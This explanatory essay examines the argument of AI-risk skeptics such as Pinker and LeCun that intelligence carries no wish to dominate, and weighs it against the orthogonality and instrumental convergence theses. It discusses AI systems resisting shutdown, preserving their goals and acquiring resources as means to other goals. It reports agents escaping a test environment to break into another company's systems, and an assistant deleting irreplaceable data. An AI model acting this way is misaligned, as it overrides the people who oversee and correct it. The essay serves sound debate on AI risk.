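# AI risk skeptics who argue that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate

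## Background: intelligence, goals and means

Some prominent scientists, the best known being the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, dismiss the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will one day seize control from humans. Much of their case rests on the claim that intelligence does not by itself make a mind want power over others. A skeptic, in this dispute, is someone who thinks an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction is very unlikely, even if they fear other harms from AI, such as lost jobs or a flood of propaganda. Their opponents, philosophers and AI researchers who think very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe on that scale, start from almost the same claim about minds.

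### Intelligence as skill in finding means

The word "intelligence" has no agreed definition. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges this and proposes a new one. In ordinary talk, the word can cover memory, quickness, good judgment and sometimes something close to wisdom. The debate about AI takeover mostly uses it in a narrower sense, to mean the ability to find and carry out effective means to a goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses it in this sense, equating intelligence with skill at prediction, planning and working out which means lead to which ends. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a similar definition, which Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) adopt in *AGI Safety Literature Review*: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything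 that acts to bring about some result. A program that plays superb chess but can do nothing else has low intelligence by this measure, because its skill covers so few environments.

Neither definition specifies which goals the agent has. By this standard, a swindler who plans brilliantly is more intelligent than a philanthropist who keeps giving money to the wrong charities. The standard captures the property that bears most directly on what a machine could accomplish, though some readers will find it a poor account of what intelligence is.

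An instrumental goal is something a person pursues because it helps them achieve something else, while a final goal is something they pursue for its own sake. Suppose a woman takes a second job to earn money for travel, and she wants to travel for its own sake. Money is an instrumental goal for her, and travel is a final goal. To tell the two apart, one can imagine that she no longer needs the money to travel. If someone gave her an all-expenses-paid trip around the world, she would lose her reason for taking the second job but would want to travel as much as before.

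The Scottish philosopher David Hume traced a longer chain of the same sort in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to one of his eighteenth-century books on ethics. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he may say that he needs it for his work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure. Hume ended the chain at pleasure, arguing that such chains cannot go on forever, so a person must want something for its own sake.

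People can want the same thing as a final goal or as a means to something else. A miser, for example, wants money as a final goal. People can also want power in either way, and much of the dispute between skeptics and their opponents depends on this distinction. One politician enjoys commanding people and would want office even if it achieved nothing else. This is a desire to dominate, meaning a desire for power over others as a final goal. Another finds office tiresome but needs it to get a law passed. Both campaign, raise money and outmanoeuvre their rivals, so both engage in control-seeking, which is behaviour that gains or keeps power over people or resources, whatever the motive. An observer who saw only the campaigns might be unable to tell which politician wanted power for its own sake.

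### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, as in a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, where nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. His deliberately silly examples include a machine of enormous intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, calculate the decimals of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible.

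A little decision theory shows why this seems plausible. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents an agent's final goals by a utility function u, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent values it. For each available strategy s, one adds up the values of the possible outcomes o, weighted by how probable the strategy makes them:

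EU(s) = Σ p(o | s) × u(o)

The agent then follows the strategy with the highest total, its expected utility. Suppose the woman values a trip at 1 and staying at home at 0, and the second job gives her an 80% chance of affording the trip, compared with 10% without it. The job has an expected utility of 0.8 and refusing it 0.1, so she takes it. Her neighbour, who dreads travel but would be dragged along if he could afford it, values a trip at 0 and staying at home at 1. For him, the job has an expected utility of 0.2 and refusing it 0.9, so he refuses. Both use the same probabilities and arithmetic. Better reasoning would improve their estimates and reveal strategies they had missed, but the calculation does not determine u for either of them. Tarsney grants that treating agents as maximisers of expected utility is a substantive assumption. This assumption concerns how they choose means, though,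 and leaves their final goals open.

The thesis is rooted in Hume's separation of reason from desire. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason discovers what is true and what causes what, but that these discoveries do not move anyone who is indifferent to the things concerned. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and the arithmetic alone would not move him to act. Hume also argues that a desire does not represent anything, so it cannot be false as a belief can. Reason can fault a desire only indirectly, when the desire rests on a mistaken belief or when the person chooses means that will not work. Hume therefore says that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason.

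One objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to believe certain moral truths, and that these beliefs would by themselves move it to act well. Bostrom can answer with Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate action, but he thinks the thesis can survive even if Hume is wrong. The machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be very good at planning and still never arrive at those beliefs. It might even be built so differently from us that it had nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

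Bostrom also deliberately speaks of intelligence rather than rationality, a term many philosophers use in a more demanding sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday until that day arrives. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and the thesis concerns only skill at planning.

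The qualifications "more or less" and "in principle" limit the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wished to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy, much less that all goals are equally likely in practice.

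In his paper, Bostrom used the thesis to argue that we cannot simply assume a machine far more intelligent than any human would be good because of its intelligence. People naturally expect this because they associate great intellect with curiosity, benevolence, humility and a certain indifference to possessions. Bostrom thought builders might manage to make a superintelligent machine with the goal of promoting human welfare, but they could also make one whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi, and he suspected that this would be technically easier.

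*Orthogonality* gives a more vivid version of the reply. It is an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts catastrophe from superintelligent machines. The supplement describes a man who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed his family. Realizing that cubes are boring will not make him stop, because he needs the money. It then describes a mind that is equally able to work out how to make cubes but has no family or wage, and whose actions are steered directly by that calculation. Boredom with cubes would not stop this mind either. It could get top marks in an ethics exam and still go on making cubes, because knowing which action is the most moral would play no part in selecting its actions. The example seems to me a fair defence of the possibility of such a mind, but it leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

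Not everyone accepts that intelligence and goals are separate. The main rival tradition descends from Immanuel Kant, and Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) summarizes it, rather loosely, as the view that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. Even convergence would not guarantee safety, since superintelligent machines might converge on values that leave no place for human beings. A newer objection comes from biology. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence involves values from the start, as what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of organisms, but it is much less clear that it applies to machines, which nobody bred to survive.

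### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In his view, intelligent machines would therefore behave alike in some ways even if their final goals could be almost anything, and giving a system harmless goals would not be enough to make it harmless.

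Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so if it were capable enough, it would try to prevent that. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources. It would do these things because they lead to more chess, even though nobody gave it a fear of death or a desire to steal.

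Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, because certain things are useful for almost any purpose in a wide range of situations. Four of these goals come up often.

- **Staying in operation.** An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being there. For software that can copy itself, the survival of any one copy may count for little.
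- **Keeping one's goals unchanged.** Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to burn books. Judged by the agent's present goal, that change would be a disaster, so it has reason to prevent it. There are exceptions: an agent might adopt a new goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.
- **Gaining resources.** Nearly every project takes energy, matter and time. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could use more resources to check its count again and again, provided that checking cost it nothing it cared about.
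- **Improving oneself.** Better reasoning usually means better plans, though an agent with a reliable adviser may not find the improvement worth the expense.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. They file because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. Tarsney observes that many or all of the goals on the usual list are ways of having power, in the broad sense of being able to get things done. A machine could therefore, in principle, seek control without any desire to dominate. But Bostrom adds that an agent may not find it worthwhile to seize resources if it lacks cheap technology or faces rivals of similar strength.

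### Objective functions and goal specification

To give a machine a goal, engineers usually begin with an objective function, the quantity that a system is built or trained to maximize or minimize. For a route planner, this might be the total distance driven. For a language model in the first stage of its training, it is a measure of error in predicting the next piece of text. Goal specification is the wider task of getting a system to pursue what its makers want, whether they write the objective down or rely on training.

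The goal that designers specify can differ from what they want. Suppose the chess robot's designers want it to win games, so they tell it to maximize its internal count of wins. Omohundro notes that the quickest way to do this is to raise the number directly, without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid this particular problem by stating the goal in terms of events in the world. Richer goals are harder to specify because people struggle to say what they want. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that human values are too complex to state easily.

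Goal specification is separate from orthogonality. Someone could accept that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible and still think that engineers will easily avoid building one. Tarsney is unsure how hard goal specification will be.

### One premise, two conclusions

Skeptics such as Pinker and LeCun argue that intelligence is a skill that brings no wish to rule, so a machine will not try to take over unless somebody gives it that wish. Those who fear catastrophe agree that intelligence brings no such wish, but add that it also brings no concern for human welfare and, as Tarsney puts it, no built-in aversion to power. They see the independence of intelligence from goals as a reason for worry when it is combined with instrumental convergence and doubts about goal specification. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) lists this independence as one of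 the two premises of the standard argument that AI threatens human survival.

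## The skeptics' argument that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, made most of the argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). It was one of nearly 200 essays that public intellectuals wrote when Edge.org asked what they thought about machines that think. Pinker asked why an intelligent machine would want to disable the safeguards its makers had given it. He thought that people who expect this were projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence itself. He made the case at greater length in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his contribution to the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*.

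In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his research on neural networks.

The two versions overlap enough for one reconstruction to cover both:

1. Intelligence supplies the means to a goal and does not supply the goal.
2. Humans wish to dominate because natural selection gave them that wish.
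3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So an AI system will have no wish to dominate unless someone builds it in.
5. No sensible person would build it in.
6. So an AI takeover is very unlikely.

### What Pinker and LeCun state and what they imply

Pinker, LeCun and Zador all distinguish intelligence from the goals it serves. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use new means to attain a goal, and he calls the goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". LeCun and Zador define it as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal survive but do not make it want to dominate others.

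The skeptics attribute the human wish to dominate to evolution. Pinker traces despots and serial killers to certain hormone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. In his 2019 essay, he argues more broadly that because natural selection is competitive, human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. LeCun and Zador say that among our often violent ancestors, intelligence was the key to social dominance and helped people reproduce. They cite elephants and orangutans to suggest that an intelligent species need not be domineering.

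Only LeCun and Zador say explicitly that AI systems never went through natural selection. Pinker implies it by contrasting brains that evolved with systems that humans designed.

The fourth step is harder to find in Pinker. He writes that no law of complex systems forces intelligent agents to become ruthless megalomaniacs, so a machine *need not* want power. The argument requires the stronger claim that it *will not*, which he supports mainly by asking, rhetorically, why it would. LeCun and Zador do make the stronger claim. They argue that evolution gave animals a survival instinct and that the impulse to dominate grew out of it. In their view, a machine that never had to evolve has neither, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

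Even if all of this is true, showing that machines lack the human source of a wish to dominate does not show that they lack the wish, just as someone who has never gambled may still be in debt from buying a house. The skeptics also have to rule out every other source apart from deliberate design. The political scientist Yascha Mounk mentions one candidate in a podcast conversation from September 2026. AI systems learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including many stories about machines taking over the world, and some people suspect that the systems pick up ideas about their own role from those stories. If so, a machine might acquire something like the wish even though it had no evolutionary past and nobody had decided to put it there.

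Nobody states the fifth premise exactly as it appears above. Pinker admits that a malevolent person might design a battalion of robots to cause mass destruction. He thinks this person would be unlikely to succeed, because they would need to combine a taste for pointless murder with technical brilliance, recruit a loyal, competent and perfectly secretive team, and then escape detection, betrayal and bad luck. In 2019 he considered a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer, and his advice was not to build one. His view is therefore that very few people would try and that those few would probably fail. This is more defensible than saying nobody would try, but the conclusion then depends on how difficult the project is, and that difficulty could change.

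LeCun and Zador say even less about deliberate misuse, partly because the threat they call overestimated is an *accidental* takeover, and a takeover by a machine that someone built to conquer would not be an accident. They are confident that people will turn AI into weapons. But in their last paragraph they go further, imagining a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots and saying that even then the robots will remain under our command. An argument about accidents cannot establish that, since one of the armies might belong to someone who had given it other instructions.

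Pinker also gives reasons outside the six steps. In 2015 he compared the fear of runaway computers to the Y2K bug, the computer failure widely feared in 2000. He thought that progress in AI was slow, that human-level AI was always 15 to 25 years away, and that engineers would add safeguards with the same common sense they apply to table saws and space heaters. In 2019 he added that intelligence is a collection of separate skills rather than a single power that can solve any problem. He also argued that a machine would have to learn about the world one domain at a time, at the speed events happen, and would need people to build its processors and supply its infrastructure.

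Some of these reasons have held up better than others. When Pinker wrote the later essay, he could say that the AI systems of the day worked only where no stepwise or abstract reasoning was necessary. In 2026 Mounk interviewed a fellow skeptic who has argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence. The point about needing human cooperation depends less on slow progress, but it becomes weaker as people hand more work to machines.

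### LeCun's later statements

LeCun gave a much shorter version of this argument to the *Financial Times* in October 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. According to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023), he said that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate" and that the two do not go together even in humans. If the smartest people wanted to dominate, he said, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful.

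In this version, LeCun compares people with one another instead of appealing to natural selection. He claims that the cleverest people are not the ones who end up in charge. This could be true even if evolution had given every person some appetite for power, so it supports the first premise without explaining where that appetite comes from.

In the same interview, LeCun also suggested that even human-level systems would probably pose no threat, because engineers could encode them with "moral character" that would stop them from going rogue. This fits the argument less well. If a machine would try to rule only if it wanted to, and it has no such wish, it's hard to see why it would need moral character. Perhaps LeCun meant it as a second line of defence. It would also make sense if machines could go wrong for some other reason.

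By 2026 LeCun had left Meta to lead his own company. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, though he thinks this will take several conceptual breakthroughs. He expects scientists to treat AI systems as a staff of diligent assistants, and says "we will still be their boss" even when the assistants are better at research than we are. He compares the relationship to that between a doctoral student and an adviser, except that the student is supposed to become autonomous eventually. LeCun makes no argument about domination in the conversation, which is about how science will be done, and assumes that a more capable machine will keep accepting direction.

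### Drives, autonomy and intent

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm and later turned to brain research, reaches the same conclusion from the structure of the brain. He thinks intelligence resides in the neocortex, the sheet of cells that wraps around the older parts of the brain, which South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence* puts at about 70% of the brain's volume. In a debate with the writer Sam Harris, described in *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Hawkins argued that the neocortex builds models of the world, while the "old brain" wants safety, food, sex and sleep. Engineers would copy only the neocortex.

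Hawkins expands on this idea in *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He compares a copy of the neocortex to a map, which helps people solve problems but has no intentions. He thinks a useful machine would also need a physical or virtual body, goals and safeguards. He disagrees with people who assume that goals will appear by themselves once a machine is intelligent. He compares this to expecting a computer to add a new register, a small data store inside the processor, to its own hardware.

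When asked whether this was his intuition, Hawkins said it was not, because he was talking about something he understood and was going to build. That is a good reason for confidence about machines built to his design, but a much weaker one for confidence about the systems other companies are building. Hawkins himself told the journalist Sima, in *'AI will not destroy humanity'*, that ChatGPT and similar chatbots do not understand the world as we do, and that machines that did would have to copy some principles of the brain.

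He also attaches a condition to the claim that machines have no evolutionary past. He fears self-replication, which can be deadly without any intelligence, as with viruses. He says evolution requires replication, and he urges people never to build machines that replicate themselves. If someone did, the third premise might stop being true.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, separates intelligence from autonomy. University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him as saying that an AI pursuing its own purposes is as likely as a calculator making its own calculations. In his lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017), he calls intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal notions" and illustrates them with a two-by-two table. A group of teenagers drinking on a Saturday night has high autonomy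 and low intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, has high intelligence but almost no autonomy, since it chooses its moves but cannot decide to play something else. Computer viruses are not intelligent at all, but they are dangerous because they can spread without help.

Etzioni and Bostrom both use the word "orthogonal", but Bostrom's thesis separates intelligence from final goals, while Etzioni separates it from autonomy, meaning how much a system can do without a human deciding. A machine could have a fixed and harmless goal and still have a great deal of autonomy in pursuing it. Etzioni's reassurance therefore depends on what people allow their machines to do, and he accepts this. He worries about weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill, and he wants every AI system to have an off switch that it cannot interfere with.

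Oren Etzioni and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni come closer to Pinker in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that a released prisoner may do wrong because he had desires that prison restrained, but that machines have no goals or motivations of their own, however smart they become, so autonomy has nothing to release. They find it hard to see why driverless cars would unite to march on Washington. Yet they also warn that driverless cars learn from experience and might decide to speed after noticing that other cars do. The Etzionis propose a second layer of AI systems to watch over the first, so they evidently think a machine can need oversight even if it has no motivations of its own.

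Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, does not give a machine intentions or wants. He thought the Roomba might be the robot with the most volition. It cleans on a schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture and circles over a dirty patch until the sound of dirt in its suction system dies down, but it does not know that people or houses exist. To be successfully malevolent, an AI would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools, and a deep enough knowledge of humans to outwit them. He guessed that building such an AI would most likely take centuries.

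Brooks treats intention as another hard problem that engineers have not yet solved. Pinker's argument, if it is sound, applies to a machine of any intelligence, whereas Brooks's stops applying once engineers build a machine with intentions. Brooks also calls what is missing "volitional intelligence", which suggests that he considers a will part of complete intelligence and does not really accept that goals are extraneous to it.

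Jerry Kaplan, the skeptic Mounk interviewed in 2026, is an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford. He takes the abilities of current AI systems seriously, so he cannot base his skepticism on their weakness. He puts extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow and deciding to wipe us out. He blames films for the fear and objects when people talk as if AI systems had intentions or independent goals. He sees them as products, which can be dangerous in the way a toy is dangerous if a child can choke on it.

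Mounk asks Kaplan about an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking abilities. Mounk says the agents left the closed environment they were supposed to stay in and searched the internet for help with the test problems. Kaplan rejects the picture of a thousand cunning agents plotting an escape. He says it was one program running many copies of itself after the testers had deliberately switched off its safety controls, and that the fault lay with people who had designed the test badly. He may well be right about the blame, but that doesn't explain why the program did what it did. Mounk's account gives a reason that involves no ill will, since the agents were trying to do well on a test.

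### Film robots, conquerors and the published case

Many of these writers say whom they are arguing against, and they often cite films. LeCun and Zador name HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence system that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Brooks lists *2001*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*, and says that in each, a computer decides that humans cannot be trusted to run things. He then dismisses worry about "intentionally evil" AI as fearmongering.

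Pinker also describes an inference from human history: humans have used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate other animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated others, so a machine more intelligent than us would do the same to us. His argument is a strong reply, because if human conquerors acted on appetites that evolution gave them, their record is weak evidence about an agent without those appetites. The Etzionis attribute a similar inference to Bostrom, who they say expects AI to dominate humans as humans outcompeted gorillas.

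The computer scientist Danny Hillis seems to hold the view Pinker attacks. Answering the same Edge.org question in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), he predicted that thinking machines would be ambitious like us and "hungry for power—both physical and computational". But the phrase is ambiguous, because physical and computational power could mean electricity and processors, which a machine might want for many purposes.

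The published case for catastrophe, made in Omohundro's 2008 paper on basic drives and Bostrom's 2012 paper on instrumental goals, does not depend on machines that hate us or enjoy giving orders. Both papers were available to all of these skeptics. According to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, the prompt that Pinker answered named Bostrom and superintelligence.

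MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, accuses him of not addressing why Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had such an impact. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praises Brooks for dispelling common myths about current AI, and describes two stereotypes that hinder discussion. Some people hear "AI" and imagine mad scientists with a robot army, while some researchers hear a warning about AI and imagine a technophobe who has seen too many films.

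The complaint is fairer to some skeptics than to others. LeCun and Zador do not discuss the published case in their article. Pinker knows about it, and in 2019 he treated it as a separate, newer fear that machines might subjugate us by accident while pursuing a goal we gave them. His reply to that fear concerns what it takes to be intelligent, and it must be judged separately because his remarks about alpha males do not address that fear.

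### The missing premise

Even if the first five premises are true, so that AI systems have no desire to dominate and nobody gives them one, it does not follow that a takeover is very unlikely. That conclusion also requires the premise that only a desire to dominate would lead AI systems to seek control.

A little probability shows how much depends on this. Let D mean that some very capable AI system desires to dominate, and T that an AI takeover happens. Then

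P(T) = P(D) × P(T | D) + P(not D) × P(T | not D)

Suppose, for illustration, that the skeptics persuade us that P(D) is 1 in 1,000. The first product is then at most 1 in 1,000, however dangerous such a machine would be. The second product is almost equal to P(T | not D), the chance of a takeover by machines with no desire to dominate, and the five premises don't include an estimate of it. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the total is at most about 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in 10, the total is about 1 in 10, and lowering P(D) further would hardly change it. The missing premise amounts to the claim that P(T | not D) is zero.

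The politician who wants office only to get a law passed gives some reason to doubt that claim, as does Omohundro's chess robot, because both seek control purely as a means. This matters particularly for LeCun and Zador, who describe the typical film computer as doing whatever it must to survive, including ruling over us. Domination is already a means to survival in that plot. They reply that machines have no survival instinct, but that only rules out survival as a final goal. Survival could still be useful to a machine for reaching another goal.

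The skeptics' own examples help only a little here. Etzioni imagines telling a digital assistant to reduce the use of his hard drive. The assistant means no harm, but it follows the instruction by deleting an irreplaceable dataset and a funding proposal, along with every copy. This example and Kaplan's toy show that a machine can do damage without wanting to, but neither machine gains any power by it. In Mounk's account of the Hugging Face incident, the agents did gain access to something they were not supposed to have, for the sake of a test score. That is control-seeking on a small scale, still very far from a takeover.

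A skeptic could therefore adopt a weaker premise, that control-seeking without a desire to dominate will be rare, limited, or easy to stop. Pinker's points about safeguards and human cooperation would support this premise, but they are claims about engineering and institutions and do not follow from the separation of intelligence from goals. One of the goals that Pinker says evolution bundled with human reasoning, amassing resources, is also on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, so a machine that did not inherit the desire for resources might still have a use for them in pursuing other goals.

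## How far this agrees with the orthogonality thesis

Pinker's remark that goals are extraneous to intelligence is consistent with Bostrom's paper on the orthogonality thesis. Both men also warn against projecting human motives onto machines. Bostrom borrows an example of this mistake from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found such women attractive and probably didn't consider whether an alien would too.

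Bostrom also makes the skeptics' point about evolution. He expects evolved aliens to care about things like food, injury and offspring, and perhaps reputation if they are social. But he argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

Despite this agreement, the two sides reach opposite conclusions, partly because people mean quite different things when they say that intelligence and goals are independent.

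### Four meanings of independence

Someone who says that intelligence and goals are independent could mean any of these:

- (a) Intelligence does not entail a desire to dominate.
- (b) More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
- (c) Among the AI systems that people are likely to build, intelligence and final goals are uncorrelated.
- (d) The makers of an AI system can choose its goals.

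Claim (b) is the orthogonality thesis, and (a) follows from it. If (b) is true, a brilliant machine could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal, and so have no desire to dominate. One such case is enough, because intelligence entails a desire only if every intelligent being must have it. In a talk for Big Think, Pinker gives women as a real example, describing them as a highly advanced form of intelligence that tends not to have megalomaniacal or genocidal desires.

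The example is a joke, but it supports (a). Neither it nor any number of similar examples could establish (b). Suppose every mind above a certain level of intelligence became kind. Intelligence would still not entail a desire to dominate, so (a) would be true, but (b) would be false because no mind could be both brilliant and cruel.

Claim (c) is about what people will probably build, and a claim about what is possible cannot settle that. People of any height can love basketball, but tall people may well be more likely to take it up. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, gives the example of a species that strives for its own extinction, which is possible but which we shouldn't expect natural selection to produce.

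Claim (d) doesn't follow from (b) either. A child of almost any ability can grow up to love almost any subject, but parents who want a musician may not get one. Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine will do, and one is to look at what its designers want. He says this works if they can engineer a goal that the machine will stably pursue. He doesn't assume that they can, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply it.

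The word "orthogonal" makes (b) and (c) easy to confuse. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes a later formulation in which Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables". He then explains that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, which is (b). But a statistician would take "independent variables" to mean that knowing one doesn't help you predict the other, which is close to (c).

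*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people worried about AI for moving from the claim that an unfriendly machine is possible to the claim that it is likely or almost certain. The author ran an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 people chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The polls are too small, and their results too dependent on wording, to show how common the confusion is. But the post also gives a published example, a paper that calls the goals of an intelligence "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom in support.

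There are reasons to doubt (c) even if (b) is true. The same post suggests a machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. In that case, machines that understood people better would also tend to behave better.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour intelligence and keeping options open will have a Darwinian advantage. This correlation between intelligence and goals is less comforting, because the argument does not guarantee that the winners will be compatible with humans. Wanting to keep one's options open for its own sake is also not very far from wanting control.

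The skeptics need the desire to dominate to be rare among very intelligent machines, but (c) could be true even if that desire were common at every level of intelligence. For example, if nine in ten dull machines and nine in ten brilliant ones wanted to dominate, intelligence and the desire to dominate would be uncorrelated.

### Weak and strong forms of the thesis

The orthogonality thesis itself comes in weaker and stronger versions. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, separate two of them by asking whether the agent's surroundings matter. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can think as well as a person about most things. The two versions differ in the order of "every" and "some":

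- Weak: for more or less every pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal, there is *some* environment in which the two are compatible.
- Strong: in *every* environment, more or less every such pairing is compatible.

Their objection to the strong version comes from game theory. Suppose an AGI wants Alice to treat it nicely and promises her a reward if she does. Once she has been nice, the AGI gains nothing more by rewarding her. Alice expects this, so she doesn't believe the promise and treats the AGI badly. The AGI would do better, even by the standard of its original goal, if it could visibly change its goals so that it strongly disliked breaking its word. A more intelligent machine might be better at spotting such opportunities, so its intelligence would affect its final goals.

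According to Miller and his co-authors, how much an AGI would change its goals depends on how many rivals it has and how strong they are. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else would have no need to win anyone's trust, so the full orthogonality thesis would apply to it. An AGI with a few strong rivals would probably alter its goals somewhat. If many evenly matched AGIs were fighting to survive, each might abandon nearly all of its original goals, and they might all end up with almost the same goals as each other.

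A skeptic could find some support in the paper, which opens with a story about a paperclip-making AGI. Afraid that its programmers will switch it off, the AGI rewrites itself to care about them, and later about humanity as well. But the change only helps the AGI if other agents can see at least part of its goals, and an AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have little reason to make it. Miller and colleagues also accept that an AGI could have a goal that seems pointless to us. Their examples count against the strong version of the thesis but not the weak one.

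Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes the weak and strong forms differently. The weak form holds that, for any goal an agent could feasibly work towards, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in how it reflects on itself. Someone might accept the weak form and still think that a brilliant paperclip maker would have to be abnormal and far harder to design than a brilliant machine with sensible goals, but the strong form rules that out.

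Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), hold something close to Arbital's strong form. They write in *Orthogonality* that, in principle, pursuing a goal for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means to something else. For example, carpentry is as difficult for someone who learns it because she needs a table as for someone who learns it because he enjoys it.

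These two are about as pessimistic as anyone in the debate, and they assert more firmly than the skeptics do that intelligence and goals are independent. But they don't base their pessimism on this. They say the thesis doesn't address how easy it is to give an AI one goal or another, and that any way of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They argue separately that gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments by which companies train current systems, tends to produce strange and unintended preferences.

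### What each side asserts

The table sets the four claims against the positions of the skeptics and of opponents such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares.

| Claim | Do the skeptics assert it? | Do they need it? | Do their opponents assert it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Intelligence does not entail a desire to dominate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Any intelligence can go with any final goal | Roughly, though Pinker is inconsistent | No | Yes |
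| (c) The two are uncorrelated in the AI systems likely to be built | Not directly | No, but they need the desire to be rare in very intelligent systems | No, though some of their readers do |
| (d) The makers can choose the goals | Yes | Yes, at least well enough to avoid dangerous goals | No, they doubt that it will be easy |

Both sides accept (a). The opponents' standard argument also relies on (b), which the skeptics don't need. The skeptics tend to talk as if they accept (b) too, although Pinker counts the ability to balance conflicting goals as part of intelligence, which would seem to rule out some combinations of intelligence and goals.

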